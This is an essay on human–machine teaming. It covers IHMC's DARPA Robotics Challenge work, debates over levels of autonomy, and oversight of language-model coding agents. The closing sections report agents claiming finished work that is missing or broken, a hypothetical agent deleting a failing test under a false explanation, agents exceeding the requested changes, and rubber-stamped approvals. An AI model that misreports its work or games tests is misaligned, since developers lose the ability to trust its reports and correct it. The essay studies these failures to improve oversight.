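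The Robot Report wrote that IHMC used a "sliding scale of autonomy", the idea that Johnson and his colleagues had criticized. It described the approach of third-placed Tartan Rescue as similar, and quoted the team's leader, Tony Stentz, explaining that the robot and the human each did what they were good at, which is close to Fitts's list. Teams could evidently build similar systems while holding different theories of them. This similarity weakens the case that coactive design caused IHMC's success, though it supports the broader idea of letting people and robots help each other.

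WPI-CMU's robot met part of the Basic Compact. Its software estimated the forces between the robot and its surroundings to detect when it was about to push itself over. The robot then froze, which gave the operator time to step in. During the drill task, the robot began to tip itself over and stopped, and the operator brought it back to a safe position. ASME's *5 Lessons from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* reports that WPI-CMU scored 14 of 16 points over the two days without a fall or a reset. IHMC scored 15 with two falls, and its best run was faster.

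The comparison also shows that operators on all of the top six teams made major errors, which led to falls, resets, long delays or failed tasks. Atkeson and colleagues concluded that operators were responsible for much of the robots' good performance and for many of their failures. They wanted interfaces with as few options as possible, perhaps little more than a green "go" button and a larger red "stop" button.

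IHMC's experience with the joint controls counts against going that far, as does another finding by Atkeson and colleagues, that operators wanted to control robots at many levels, from single joints to whole tasks, and to switch between them quickly. One compromise would be to hide the rarely used controls until something fails, but operators who have not practised with them may then be unable to use them under pressure.

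Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, provide evidence from outside the IHMC team. They compared each team's methods of interaction with its number of attempts, task times and critical incidents. Teams tended to do better when they balanced the operator's abilities with the robot's, and when they combined data from several sensors in displays that could use different frames of reference. IHMC's 3D view is one such display. But the teams also differed in their robots, budgets and experience, so these correlations cannot show that adopting the same methods would have improved a team's performance.

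### Walking, software and practice

The Virtual Robotics Challenge is a fairer comparison than the Finals in one respect, because all the teams had the same robot, although their walking software differed. IHMC had worked on walking for years and began with it because it was the team's strength. Better walking probably explains part of IHMC's lead over teams whose robots fell about 20 times or more. It explains less of the 13-point gap to the runner-up, whose robot fell as often as IHMC's, although a fall could set a team back more or less depending on when it happened and whether the robot could get up.

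IHMC's software practices may also explain its success. The team ran automatic tests whenever a programmer changed the code, and designed its programs so that one could crash and restart without bringing down the robot. When the operator's screen crashed during one hose run, the team recovered and scored all four points. IHMC calls this ability to restart a major reason for its success. Good testing was not enough by itself, however, since IHMC's tests missed the bug on the stairs and other leading teams also missed bugs despite extensive testing.

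Operator skill may have mattered just as much. Anybody on the team could try out as an operator, but to qualify they had to complete a task many times and nearly always score full marks. They had to qualify again whenever the software changed. Operators practised on courses harder than DARPA's examples, with steeper hills and stickier mud. In the virtual competition, nobody operated the robot in more than one event.

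These explanations overlap with coactive design. An operator can practise recovering from a failed script only if the interface allows it, and reliable walking leaves the operator free to attend to other things. Johnson and colleagues also acknowledge that a creative designer could have invented their virtual hose and arms without the method. They claim that coactive design offers a repeatable way to arrive at such features, along with criteria for judging them. One team's victory is not enough to test that claim. A test would require several teams to design for the same task with and without the method.

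The changes to the hose script are better evidence, because the robot, the task and the engineers stayed the same while the support for the operator improved. But the team published no success rates for the first two versions, and it was improving other parts of the system at the same time.

Most of what is known about IHMC's design also comes from the people who built it. Matthew Johnson, the lead author of the coactive design papers, was one of the strategists in the control room at the Finals, and Duncan Calvert was the co-pilot. They knew closely what the operators did, but they also had a reason to judge their method favorably. They did report their falls, bugs and forgotten steps in detail. Even the study by Atkeson and colleagues relied partly on what IHMC told them.

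### Humanoids since the competition

After the Finals, IHMC concluded that robots were not ready for real disasters. The robots lacked balance, autonomy and the ability to recognize problems, and operators had made up for these weaknesses during the competition. The team set out to make its Atlas robot more autonomous while still letting the operator intervene. By 2016, Atlas could find balls on the floor, walk to them and pick them up by itself. If the operator noticed a badly placed footstep, they could pause the robot, correct the step and let it continue. They could also point out an object that the robot was slow to find.

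IHMC's long-term aim was for a robot to complete all the competition tasks autonomously. This is consistent with the group's earlier criticism of the pursuit of autonomy if, as they believed, people can still usefully help a robot that could manage alone.

Calvert traces IHMC's current software to the competition scripts. Operators now arrange actions in a behaviour tree, a branching structure that determines what the robot does next and what it tries if something fails. They can preview actions, reorder them, choose which one comes next and edit them while the system runs. The editable hose script offered simpler versions of several of these functions.

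The robots can do much more without help than Atlas could in 2013. In 2026, IHMC's electric humanoid, Alex, went through doors automatically and sorted coloured balls as a person put them on a table. Image-recognition software detected the objects, a job the operator had done in the hose task. IHMC also added a way to use a large language model to check whether a condition in the tree is true, and the result can affect what the robot does next.

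With these jobs automated, the operator's main job has shifted towards teaching the robot new tasks and adapting old ones. Calvert's tests reflect this, since two of his three hypotheses concern how quickly people can create behaviours and then adapt, extend or combine them. Getting Alex through its first pull door took from 20 to 24 January 2026. On 22 February, Calvert built a push door behaviour from scratch, and on 26 March he adapted Alex's door behaviour to a break room door. These dates suggest the work became faster, but the first job also involved a new robot, and pull doors are usually harder because the robot has to move out of the way.

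Operators also have less time to help a faster robot during a movement. In 2013, an operator could pause a script, look at the hose from several angles and adjust the robot's hand before it closed. If a robot is to walk through a door without stopping, most of that checking has to happen beforehand, while the operator previews and edits the behaviour, or after a failure, when somebody has to work out which step to change.

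## What did human-agent teaming take from the critique?

While IHMC was developing coactive design for its robots, other researchers and military planners were also starting to describe people and machines as teams. The field of human-agent teaming, also called human-autonomy teaming or human-machine teaming, studies how people work with software agents or robots towards shared goals. It adopted much of the critics' vocabulary and turned many of their findings into requirements for designers. It made less use of their method, and it kept using levels of autonomy.

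### A Pentagon panel drops the levels

The critics' most prominent official success was *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), in which a Defense Science Board task force advised the US Department of Defense to abandon levels of autonomy. The board advises the Secretary of Defense, and in 2010 the department had asked it how the armed forces could use autonomy more aggressively. The task force found that the services were spending a great deal of time and money on competing definitions of autonomy. Many planners had also tried to turn ideas from the 1970s, mostly Sheridan's, into development roadmaps with levels as milestones.

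The task force's main objection was that levels direct attention to the computer rather than to how well the computer and its operator work together. Levels also suggest that engineers can build a vehicle to operate at one level for a whole mission, although a drone is at several levels at once whenever its operator handles some functions and its computer handles others. The task force did not blame Sheridan for this. It thought the roadmaps were based on popularized versions of his work and on a misunderstanding of what the levels were for.

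David Woods, one of the critics, was among the ten task force members who served under co-chairs Robin Murphy, a roboticist, and James Shields of Draper Laboratory. The report's bibliography lists the ten challenges of 2004, Christoffersen and Woods's advice on team players, and two early papers on coactive design. The report therefore doesn't independently confirm the critique. But the other members included computer scientists, defence executives and retired generals and admirals, so Woods's ideas had at least persuaded people outside his field.

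In place of levels, the task force proposed that designers look at a system in three ways. They should consider everyone who depends on it, from the operator steering a single drone to the commander assigning dozens of aircraft. They should follow the mission through time, because software that plans a route before take-off may also need to notice during the flight that the plan is out of date. And they should examine five trade-offs that extra autonomy can upset:

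| What designers have to balance | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The best results in expected conditions, and the ability to cope with surprises | The system becomes brittle |
| Efficient planning, and thorough checking | The system follows a plan that no longer fits |
| Central control, and distributed control | Coordination becomes expensive |
| A close view, and a wide view | People receive more data than they can use |
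| Short-term goals, and long-term goals | Collaboration breaks down |

The task force also cited an article Hoffman and Woods had published the year before on five fundamental trade-offs in systems of people and machines.

The Predator drone illustrates two of these trade-offs. As commanders asked for more coverage, it became common for 170 people to support a single patrol. The drone also collected so much data that the services needed 30% more analysts, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on the ground. Rating the aircraft's level of autonomy would not have revealed either problem.

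Although the task force rejected levels of autonomy, it still wanted more autonomy. Small army drones often needed two soldiers, one to fly and one to watch the video. The task force thought existing software would let one soldier tell several drones what to search for and attend to them part-time.

The report is harder to reconcile with the critics' attack on function allocation. Its new framework was meant to focus design on the "explicit allocation of cognitive functions" between the human and the computer, a practice Dekker and Woods had told designers to abandon ten years earlier. The task force did add that the allocation could change during a mission, and that more autonomy makes coordination more important. But it offered no procedure for finding out what the operator and the computer would need from each other. Johnson and his colleagues did not publish their worksheet for that purpose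 until 2014.

The advice reached the department's planners. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a briefing to the defence industry, repeated it along with the board's definition of autonomy. The advice had also prompted Bradshaw and colleagues to write their 2013 essay on the myths of autonomous systems. But the framework was more cumbersome than the scale it was meant to replace. An official can write "level 6" in a contract, whereas the trade-offs require a long discussion and do not indicate when a design is good enough. Even the task force swapped the descriptions of two trade-offs in one list.

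### From research findings to "shall"

Military buyers usually specify a system by listing what it "shall" do. Advice that does not fit this form is easy to ignore, even when everyone agrees with it. *Quenching Thirst for Human-Machine Teaming Guidance*, by Walker, Dominguez and colleagues, gives this as one reason research on people and automation had so little effect on the systems the military bought. The paper therefore rewrites the research as requirements.

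McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018) published the full set of requirements in the *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*. Most of them worked at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. They sorted the requirements into ten themes, including observability, predictability, directability, common ground and the directing of attention. They cited the critics for many of the requirements. For example, the requirement that a machine understand and predict what its human teammates will do came from the ten challenges.

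Three examples illustrate the requirements. An automatic telescope that closes its dome tells the astronomer that it did so because of high wind. A cockpit assistant that recommends a route also states that it did not take the wind into account. Another assistant interrupts at once if the operator misses a step in a life-critical procedure, but holds back routine sensor news for two minutes until the procedure is over.

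To adapt the general list to a particular system, designers interview at least three experienced people in each role, for about 90 minutes each. The first half-hour covers the person's job and the planned machine. The remaining hour covers teaming, with questions such as whether they remember being confused about what a system was doing. Designers then sort the answers by theme and write specific requirements. For example, if a drone operator mentions that the radio link fails in canyons, the general requirement to fail gracefully could become a requirement to warn that the link is about to fail, show where the drone is likely to be, and estimate when the link will return.

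In coactive design, a designer uses an interdependence analysis table to work out what a particular relationship requires. McDermott and colleagues instead start from a list of things that are usually good and ask users which matter. Interviews can uncover experience that engineers lack, which helps with the task analysis that coactive design leaves to somebody else. But the people interviewed know current equipment and may not foresee the new dependencies that future equipment will create. The list itself has only a single line about understanding the interdependencies within the team.

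Some of the critics' terms also became narrower. In coactive design, directability means that people and machines can direct each other. In the MITRE guide, only the human directs, and the machine's side is covered under directing attention. The guide defines predictability as observability about the future, meaning that the machine tells people what it intends to do. That definition leaves out machines that behave as people expect without announcing anything, though the detailed requirements include this.

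Turning advice into requirements also hides conflicts between them. The guide requires a machine to be predictable "under all circumstances" and to adjust its behaviour to different operators. Klein and colleagues had written that predictability and adaptability conflict, and the guide cites their paper for the predictability requirement. A designer can balance the two as aims, but once they are "shall" statements a contractor has to satisfy both unless somebody rewrites them. An inspector can easily check whether an operator can switch the automation off, but other requirements, such as that a machine "understands" the operator's goals, would be very hard to test.

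The guide also includes levels of autonomy, requiring machines to let operators switch between levels and to tell operators when the level changes. This is adjustable autonomy, now presented as a form of directability. The Pentagon's roadmaps had used levels as goals for engineers to reach, but McDermott and colleagues use them as settings for an operator to choose from.

### Teaming as a kind of intelligence

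The MITRE guide was for human factors specialists, but Matthew Johnson and Alonso Vera of NASA's Ames Research Center wanted to reach the people building artificial intelligence. In *No AI Is an Island* (2019), they argued that AI needs "teaming intelligence", which they defined as the knowledge, skills and strategies for managing interdependence.

The computer that helps a coastguard coordinator choose where to send a lifeboat illustrates all three. It would need to know that the coordinator may hear from witnesses, and it would need a way to accept their reports. It would also need the judgement to hold back a recommendation while the coordinator is on the phone to a witness.

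Johnson and Vera kept coactive design's definition of interdependence, including its hard and soft forms, but changed who has to understand it. In coactive design, the designer finds the dependencies and builds mechanisms to support them. A machine with teaming intelligence would recognize some of them itself and decide when to share information or ask for help. Johnson and Vera warned that developers could not add teaming intelligence at the end as a separate module, because it affects which abilities an AI system should have.

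They also claimed that smarter machines need more of it. The US Department of Defense's investments in autonomy had raised its operating costs instead of lowering them, and pilots need longer training for more advanced airliners. Both facts fit the claim but don't prove it, because new equipment is often expensive and complicated for other reasons.

Johnson and Vera's best evidence that people still contribute comes from aviation. In a 2013 study, airline pilots reported dealing with a safety-critical situation on one flight in five. If one in 10,000 of these situations would have caused an accident without the pilots' intervention, there would be one accident for every 50,000 flights, or about two a day at the time, when airlines worldwide were making roughly 100,000 flights daily. The one in 10,000 is a guess, and the pilots were judging their own work. Even so, the calculation shows how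 much human help accident statistics can leave out.

Their comparison of cars is weaker. In 2017, the safety drivers of the best self-driving cars prevented an accident about once every 50,000 miles, while ordinary drivers had an injury accident about once every 1.5 million miles. The first figure reflects only that year's technology, and it makes the cars look worse than they were because it includes accidents that would have injured nobody.

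To organize research on teaming, Johnson and Vera drew up a large grid. Its rows cover what the team knows, how it is organized, what its members can do and how they decide. Its columns cover design, planning before a job, and the job itself. Levels of autonomy take up part of one cell, as one way of dividing roles at the design stage, and adjustable autonomy takes up part of another. Johnson had listed six problems with levels in 2011, but by 2019 he was willing to give them a small place in the grid.

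Cohen, Grosz and colleagues, computer scientists who had worked on teamwork since the 1980s, replied in *The Case for Teamwork* (2019) that Johnson and Vera's argument was neither new nor as neglected as their article suggested. They listed earlier work, including the theory of joint commitment and Tambe's simulated helicopter pilots. Johnson and Vera agreed that the research existed but complained that engineers were still deploying systems with little ability to work in a team. They said their article was for people who "still do not get it". This exchange suggests that the critics had persuaded teamwork researchers more easily than the builders of AI systems.

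### Levels inside the new field

The vocabularies of teaming and levels of automation now often appear side by side. The first volume of a US Air Force series was called *Human Autonomy Teaming*. The second, *Autonomous Horizons* (Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues, 2019), has both a section on teaming and training and a "modified automation taxonomy". The abbreviations in *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023) include both OPD (observability, predictability and directability) and LOA ("level of automation", the older name for a level of autonomy).

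The National Academies' 2022 report on human-AI teaming followed the same pattern, defending levels of autonomy while praising Johnson and his colleagues. Their slides on coactive design, which are on the Academies' website, use "robot", "AI" and "agent" almost interchangeably, on the grounds that all of them have the same need for teaming.

Researchers also continued to work on adaptive automation. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, describes the field's challenge as turning autonomous systems into teammates that can take part in highly interdependent work. One of the main proposals is to estimate an operator's mental workload from physiological and behavioural data, so that the machine can detect when the person is in difficulty and adjust its help. This responds to the challenge that machines should interpret people's signals, but it uses the kind of measurement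 that Woods and Billings had doubted would achieve much.

Levels of automation survive most clearly in how some researchers define a team. For *Human–Autonomy Teaming: A Review and Analysis of the Empirical Literature*, Thomas O'Neill and colleagues reviewed 76 experiments. They used the ten levels to separate teammates from ordinary automation when deciding which experiments to include. An agent must be at level 5 or above to count as a team member. Levels 5 and 6 are partial autonomy, and levels 7 to 10 are high autonomy. The agent must also have its own role, and it and the people must depend on each other to reach a common goal.

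The boundary has odd results. A cockpit assistant that recommends a route is at level 4, so it does not count as a teammate, however well it explains itself and responds to corrections. Adding a button that lets the pilot approve the route and have the assistant fly it would raise the assistant to level 5 and make it a teammate, even though the button doesn't change how well the two of them work out which route to take.

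Drawing the line this way is practical because reviewers must sort through a very large number of automation experiments. They can usually tell from an article whether a machine could carry out its own decisions, but often not how well it coordinated. O'Neill and colleagues also required interdependence, so a machine at level 10 that ignored everyone would not qualify. Their definition is reasonable for sorting studies, but it does not imply that designers can make a machine a better teammate by giving it more autonomy.

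People can also feel that they are on a team with a machine that has little autonomy. In *Can Computers Be Teammates?* (1996), Clifford Nass, B. J. Fogg and Youngme Moon had 56 people work on a problem with a computer. They varied whether people shared a team identity with the computer and whether people believed that they and the computer depended on each other. Believing in this interdependence made people feel part of a team, but a shared identity alone did not.

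The experiment supports the critics' emphasis on interdependence, although it did not compare levels of autonomy. People who felt that they were on a team with the computer thought its information was better and conformed to it more, simply because of what the researchers had told them about the relationship. If the computer had been wrong, that feeling could have made their decisions worse.

The researchers closest to Woods have mostly avoided the question of who counts as a teammate. Morey, Jalaeian and their colleagues write about "joint activity", and their requirements and heuristics apply to a simple display as well as a robot. They kept the critics' vocabulary and turned it into practical advice, but did not adopt coactive design's coloured worksheet.

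Jalaeian and colleagues' scale of how assertive a technology can be is also ordered. At the top, where the machine acts without the person, it resembles the old levels of autonomy. But the Pentagon's roadmaps treated higher levels as progress, whereas Jalaeian and colleagues want designers to stay as low on the scale as the situation allows.

### Tool or teammate?

Some researchers think it was a mistake from the start to call a machine a teammate. Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued this in 2007, eleven years after the experiment in which people readily teamed up with a computer. They wrote that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so people may distrust them and reject them as teammates. In Stefik's summary of their view (*Roots and Requirements for Collaborative AIs*, 2024), designers should think of a robot as a tool if computers cannot have the properties that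 teammates need.

Nass's two conclusions are compatible. The experiment showed that people can feel part of a team with a machine after very little encouragement. The later paper was about whether the machine can do what a teammate must do when the work is unpredictable and the stakes are high. If people easily feel they are on a team with machines that cannot do a teammate's job, calling those machines "teammates" encourages people to trust them too much.

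Stefik traces the idea of the computer as a powerful tool to J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who later funded much early computer research in the United States. In 1960, Licklider reported that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting ready to think, mostly by finding information and plotting graphs. He and Robert Taylor wanted computers to do such work and to give groups of people a shared model to discuss. In this tradition, the team consists of people, and the computer helps them work together.

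Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, is the best-known recent defender of the tool view. In *Human-Centered AI* (2022), he argues that designers who model computers on human teammates miss what computers do well, and that they should build "supertools" that extend people's abilities. He also rejects a single scale of autonomy, on which more automation means less human control, because he thinks a good design can have a great deal of both. For example, a digital camera sets its own focus and exposure, while the photographer decides what to photograph and can change any setting.

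Shneiderman's apparent disagreement with the diagram that Bradshaw and colleagues offered in 2013 is mostly about words. The diagram places machines with high capability and little freedom in the corner for under-reliance, where Shneiderman appears to put his ideal. The Mars rovers were in that corner because NASA did not let them use abilities they had. The camera may use all its abilities without the photographer's approval, and the photographer can still overrule it. Shneiderman's "control" is close to the critics' "directability", which does not require keeping the machine from using its abilities.

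His other main argument is that only people and organizations can be held responsible for a decision, pay compensation or go to prison. If a hospital calls a faulty diagnostic program a member of the team, it may be harder to see that people chose the program, approved it and should have checked its results.

Advocates of teaming can accept this, and some have built it into their requirements. McDermott and colleagues state that humans are ultimately accountable for how a system performs, and conclude that people must be able to stop it, redirect it or take over. The Defense Science Board listed these signs that designers have divided responsibility badly: failures that investigators put down to "human error", and groups that shift risk or blame onto one another.

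Calling the machine a tool does not solve that problem either. The Patriot was legally a tool, and its crews were responsible for firing it, but they had very little time and relied on a misleading classification. Holding them responsible for a decision they could not properly check does not improve the decision. For responsibility to improve safety, people need enough observability to notice a mistake and enough directability to correct it, which the critics had been asking for.

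The critics reply to the tool camp that "team player" describes what designers should build and does not give machines the status of teammates. Stefik points out that Klein and colleagues never recommended building humanlike collaborators. They studied human teamwork to learn what coordination requires, and did not expect machines to enter a full Basic Compact. For example, it is sensible to require an autopilot to show how hard it is working, whether or not anyone thinks of it as a colleague.

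This reply works well for observability and predictability, which are useful in any complicated tool. It is less complete for the requirements where the machine influences the person. A tool does not normally negotiate goals, decide whether its user is too busy to interrupt, or refuse an instruction. Designers who think only in terms of tools may never consider giving a machine these abilities, while those who think in terms of teammates may add them where a simple control would be better.

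Whether a system is called a tool or a teammate can matter less than the details. Some fighter aircraft have an automatic system that takes over and pulls up when the pilot is about to fly into the ground. It has to act by itself because the pilot may be disoriented or unconscious, so it does not fit the idea of a tool that waits for its user. But it does not need to negotiate or understand the pilot's feelings. McDermott and colleagues describe two chevrons on the pilot's display that move towards each other as the danger grows, and the system pulls up when their tips touch. The chevrons make the system predictable, so an alert pilot can see how soon it will act and turn away first. The people who designed and approved the system remain responsible for what it does.

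The earlier papers used "team player" in a modest sense, to describe a property of a machine's design, but the critics have not always kept to that meaning. Johnson and Vera compare many technologies to a talented person who does not work well with others, and complain that they lack "social competence". This explains the problem vividly to AI researchers, but it treats teamwork as part of the machine's character.

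*Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* (2025) goes much further. It holds that AI agents are "no longer passive tools but active collaborators", and credits them with emotional intelligence and the ability to solve problems by themselves. It also calls for new approaches to "responsibility sharing". Shneiderman could agree if that means deciding which person answers for which part of an agent's work. But if it means that the agent carries some of the responsibility, the agent gains the status that the critics say they never meant to confer. The review acknowledges that people and AI still collaborate in an ad hoc way, often with disappointing results.

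Two papers from 2026 cite literature from both sides of the dispute. *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* cites work on accountability and on keeping AI under meaningful human control. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* cites several established ways of describing or rating human team members, including a scale that people use to assess themselves and their peers.

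Such scales could help compare agents, but they were developed for people, who usually bring similar basic abilities to a team. A person who gives clear progress reports probably also knows what they have done. An agent might write excellent reports that do not match its actions, and a teammate who saw only the reports would give it a high score. To test whether the agent is observable in the critics' sense, an evaluator would have to compare its reports with a record of its actions and check whether the people working with it could tell when the two differed.

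## Does the argument hold for agents built on language models?

Most AI agents now run on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to follow written instructions and produce text. Developers connect the model to tools such as a web browser, a file editor or a command line, so that it can act as well as write. If a programmer asks such an agent to add a login page to a website, it may spend an hour reading files, writing code and running tests.

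Researchers have proposed new levels of autonomy for agents built on language models, and users have run into some of the same problems as airline pilots. The critics gave advice on coordination that fits these agents well, but their expectation that people would keep a lasting advantage over machines looks much weaker.

### Levels named after the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as how far its developers have designed it to work without its user. Each of their five levels takes its name from the user's role:

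| Level | User's role | How the work goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and do parts of the work, and the user can take over the agent's part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and asks the user for preferences and expertise |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone unless it is stuck or needs a password or permission |
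| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only watch or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent for help in understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy. A level 2 agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it, does the data analysis and leaves the reading to the agent. A level 4 agent displays its plan but does not wait for comments. Feng and colleagues keep the model and its tools the same at every level because they want developers to treat autonomy as a choice, not as something that grows automatically with ability.

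Others soon took up the idea. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses these levels to help sort organizations' in-house agents by risk, with stricter controls at higher levels. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) defines its own five levels for what an organization authorizes an agent to do, regardless of what the agent can do.

### Which of the old objections still apply?

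Feng and colleagues define their levels by the user's role, which restores what the copies of Sheridan and Verplank's table left out. The levels also differ in directability. At level 2, the user can take over at any time. At level 3, the user can pause the agent and ask for changes but may have no way to take over.

They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it. Agency depends largely on an agent's tools, so an agent that can only use a calculator has little of it, even if it runs all day without supervision and is therefore highly autonomous. Autonomy in this sense is close to self-directedness. Agency is not quite the same as self-sufficiency, because an agent may use its tools badly. For example, a weak model with access to a bank account has plenty of agency but little self-sufficiency.

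*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) gives agency its own five-level scale. An agent at the lowest level can only work on the text it receives. Further up, agents can use safe local tools, then read outside sources, then make changes that are easy to undo. At the top, they can make changes that are hard to undo, such as payments. Safin and Balta argue that designers have to set autonomy and agency levels together, because the less chance people have to correct an agent, the less damage it should be able to do. An agent that summarizes new laws for an internal noticeboard can safely run without approvals, but one that files contracts cannot.

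The objection about task size still applies. In one session, a coding agent may edit files freely, ask what an unclear request means and wait for permission to delete a database, making its user an observer, a consultant and an approver in turn. Safin and Balta address this by letting the level change at individual steps, but the designer then has a map of the workflow rather than a single level for the whole agent.

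The order of the levels is also doubtful. Suppose a level 3 agent consults its user twice in a day, while a level 4 agent stops forty times for permission. The level 4 agent ranks higher but takes up more of its user's day. Feng and colleagues themselves point out that a level 4 agent that can earn money after one simple approval may be about as risky as a level 5 agent that needs no approval.

That matters because they suggest that an outside body could issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would apply only to particular tools and surroundings, which fits the critics' point that autonomy depends on the situation. But under the proposed test, an agent's level still depends on its ability. An evaluator runs the agent on a set of tasks without help, then with approvals, then with advice, until it reaches a chosen pass mark. Suppose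 it succeeds 70% of the time alone, 75% with approvals and 90% with advice. It would be at level 5 if the pass mark were 65% and at level 3 if it were 85%, with no change to its design.

The labels cause confusion too. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares Feng's scale with a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues. The 2023 labels describe the AI, which is a consultant at level 2 and a collaborator at level 3. Feng's labels describe the user, who is a collaborator at level 2 and a consultant at level 3. Safin and Balta's "observer" can step in, while Feng's can only use the off-switch. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) adds that such frameworks centre on an agent and its immediate user. In a workplace, somebody else may have the authority to approve an action or have to answer for it.

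### Approving without looking

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) piloted a survey using Feng's five roles, but developers found them difficult and slow to interpret. The researchers replaced the roles with a plain scale from close supervision to independent work, then surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026.

Developers rated how much autonomy they gave agents in eleven activities, such as planning, testing and security work. Differences between developers accounted for about 28% of the variation in these ratings, and differences between activities for only 2%. If developers mostly matched autonomy to the risks of the work, the activity should have mattered more. Wu and colleagues suggest that developers may set autonomy more by habit than by the stakes, and that many agents encourage this by applying one set of permissions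 to a whole session.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people's oversight of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, changes with experience. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action. New users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is a stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

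Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop checking every action and instead watch for trouble. This is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder jobs, which need more correction, and unhappy users may have given up long before their 750th session.

Anthropic also reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since a careful user would accept nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. The survey gives better evidence, because 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Yet approvals or warnings before risky actions were the most common safeguard, used by 63% of developers. Knowing about the dangers did not seem to help, since developers who had heard of a security or privacy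 problem with agents approved actions without close review more often than those who had not.

So two developers may both be "approvers" even though only one reads the requests. Feng and colleagues anticipated this and asked how designers could prevent "meaningless rubber stamping". One clue from the survey is that developers who inspected diffs, which show what changed in the code, were less likely to let through several dangerous kinds of action.

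Another approach is to let software do the routine checking. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, uses a classifier to review actions that its simpler rules do not settle. The classifier blocks about 4% of these and sends the agent an explanation, so the agent can often find a safer way without interrupting the user. Only about 7% of chats in this mode are interrupted. This greatly reduces the effort of coordination, but the interruption rate does not measure how many harmful actions the classifier lets through.

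### Reports, plans and corrections

Agents can describe their progress in fluent English, but that doesn't make their work observable if the descriptions are wrong. In the survey, 41% of developers often saw agents claim to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken, and only 20% said they logged or audited what their agents did.

A log of thousands of lines also needs structure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls for records that link sources to claims and approvals to effects. A person reading a research agent's report on the economy could then go from a figure to the page it came from, and a developer who approved a command could see which files it changed.

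An agent's account of its own reasoning needs the same caution. The language model generates that account just as it generates the code, and nothing guarantees that the account describes what led to the action. Suppose an agent deletes a test and explains that the test was out of date. The log can show that the agent deleted the test and that it had been failing a minute earlier. This suggests that the agent deleted it to get rid of the failure, but the log can't confirm the reason. Explanations are more useful when people can check them, as they can when an agent says in advance that it will change only two files.

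A shared plan also helps make an agent predictable, and the survey results suggest why developers need one. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than the developer asked (51%). Only 34% had stepped in to stop a risky command. These problems are mostly failures of common ground, and an agent at any level of autonomy can misunderstand a request.

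Many corrections come late. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, usually once the agent had finished its turn. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 6,000 sessions in which only 44% of the code agents wrote survived into the final version. Some of the discarded code was probably useful as an experiment, but much of it may have been avoidable if the agent had asked a question earlier.

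Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%), while users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Anthropic used Claude to sort these reasons, so the percentages are approximate. Offering a choice of approaches is a simple form of the negotiation that "Ten Challenges" asked for in 2004, when few programs could do it.

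It is less clear that agents ask at the right moments. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that could send emails and run commands but could not reliably recognize when a task was beyond them. Safin and Balta therefore distinguish escalation, in which the agent decides when to stop, from checkpoints, where it always stops. Escalation requires less human attention but, as with Fong's robot, misses mistakes the agent makes confidently.

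### Do people still add anything?

In 2013, Bradshaw and colleagues argued that people have lasting advantages over machines. By late 2026, agents were finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and had proved conjectures that had been open for decades. Finding such a proof takes invention as well as calculation, so these agents could do much of what Fitts's list assigns to people.

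A machine that is better than people at a task can still do better with a human partner. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments to see whether this happens. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations. One of the studies shows both patterns. At classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task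 are also worse at judging when to overrule the machine.

Those experiments mostly predated generative AI. The same researchers have since automated their method, using AI agents to find and analyse new studies. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers about generative AI, nearly all of them new to the analysis. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. If scores follow a bell curve, the average combined score would fall at about the 36th percentile of the better party's scores.

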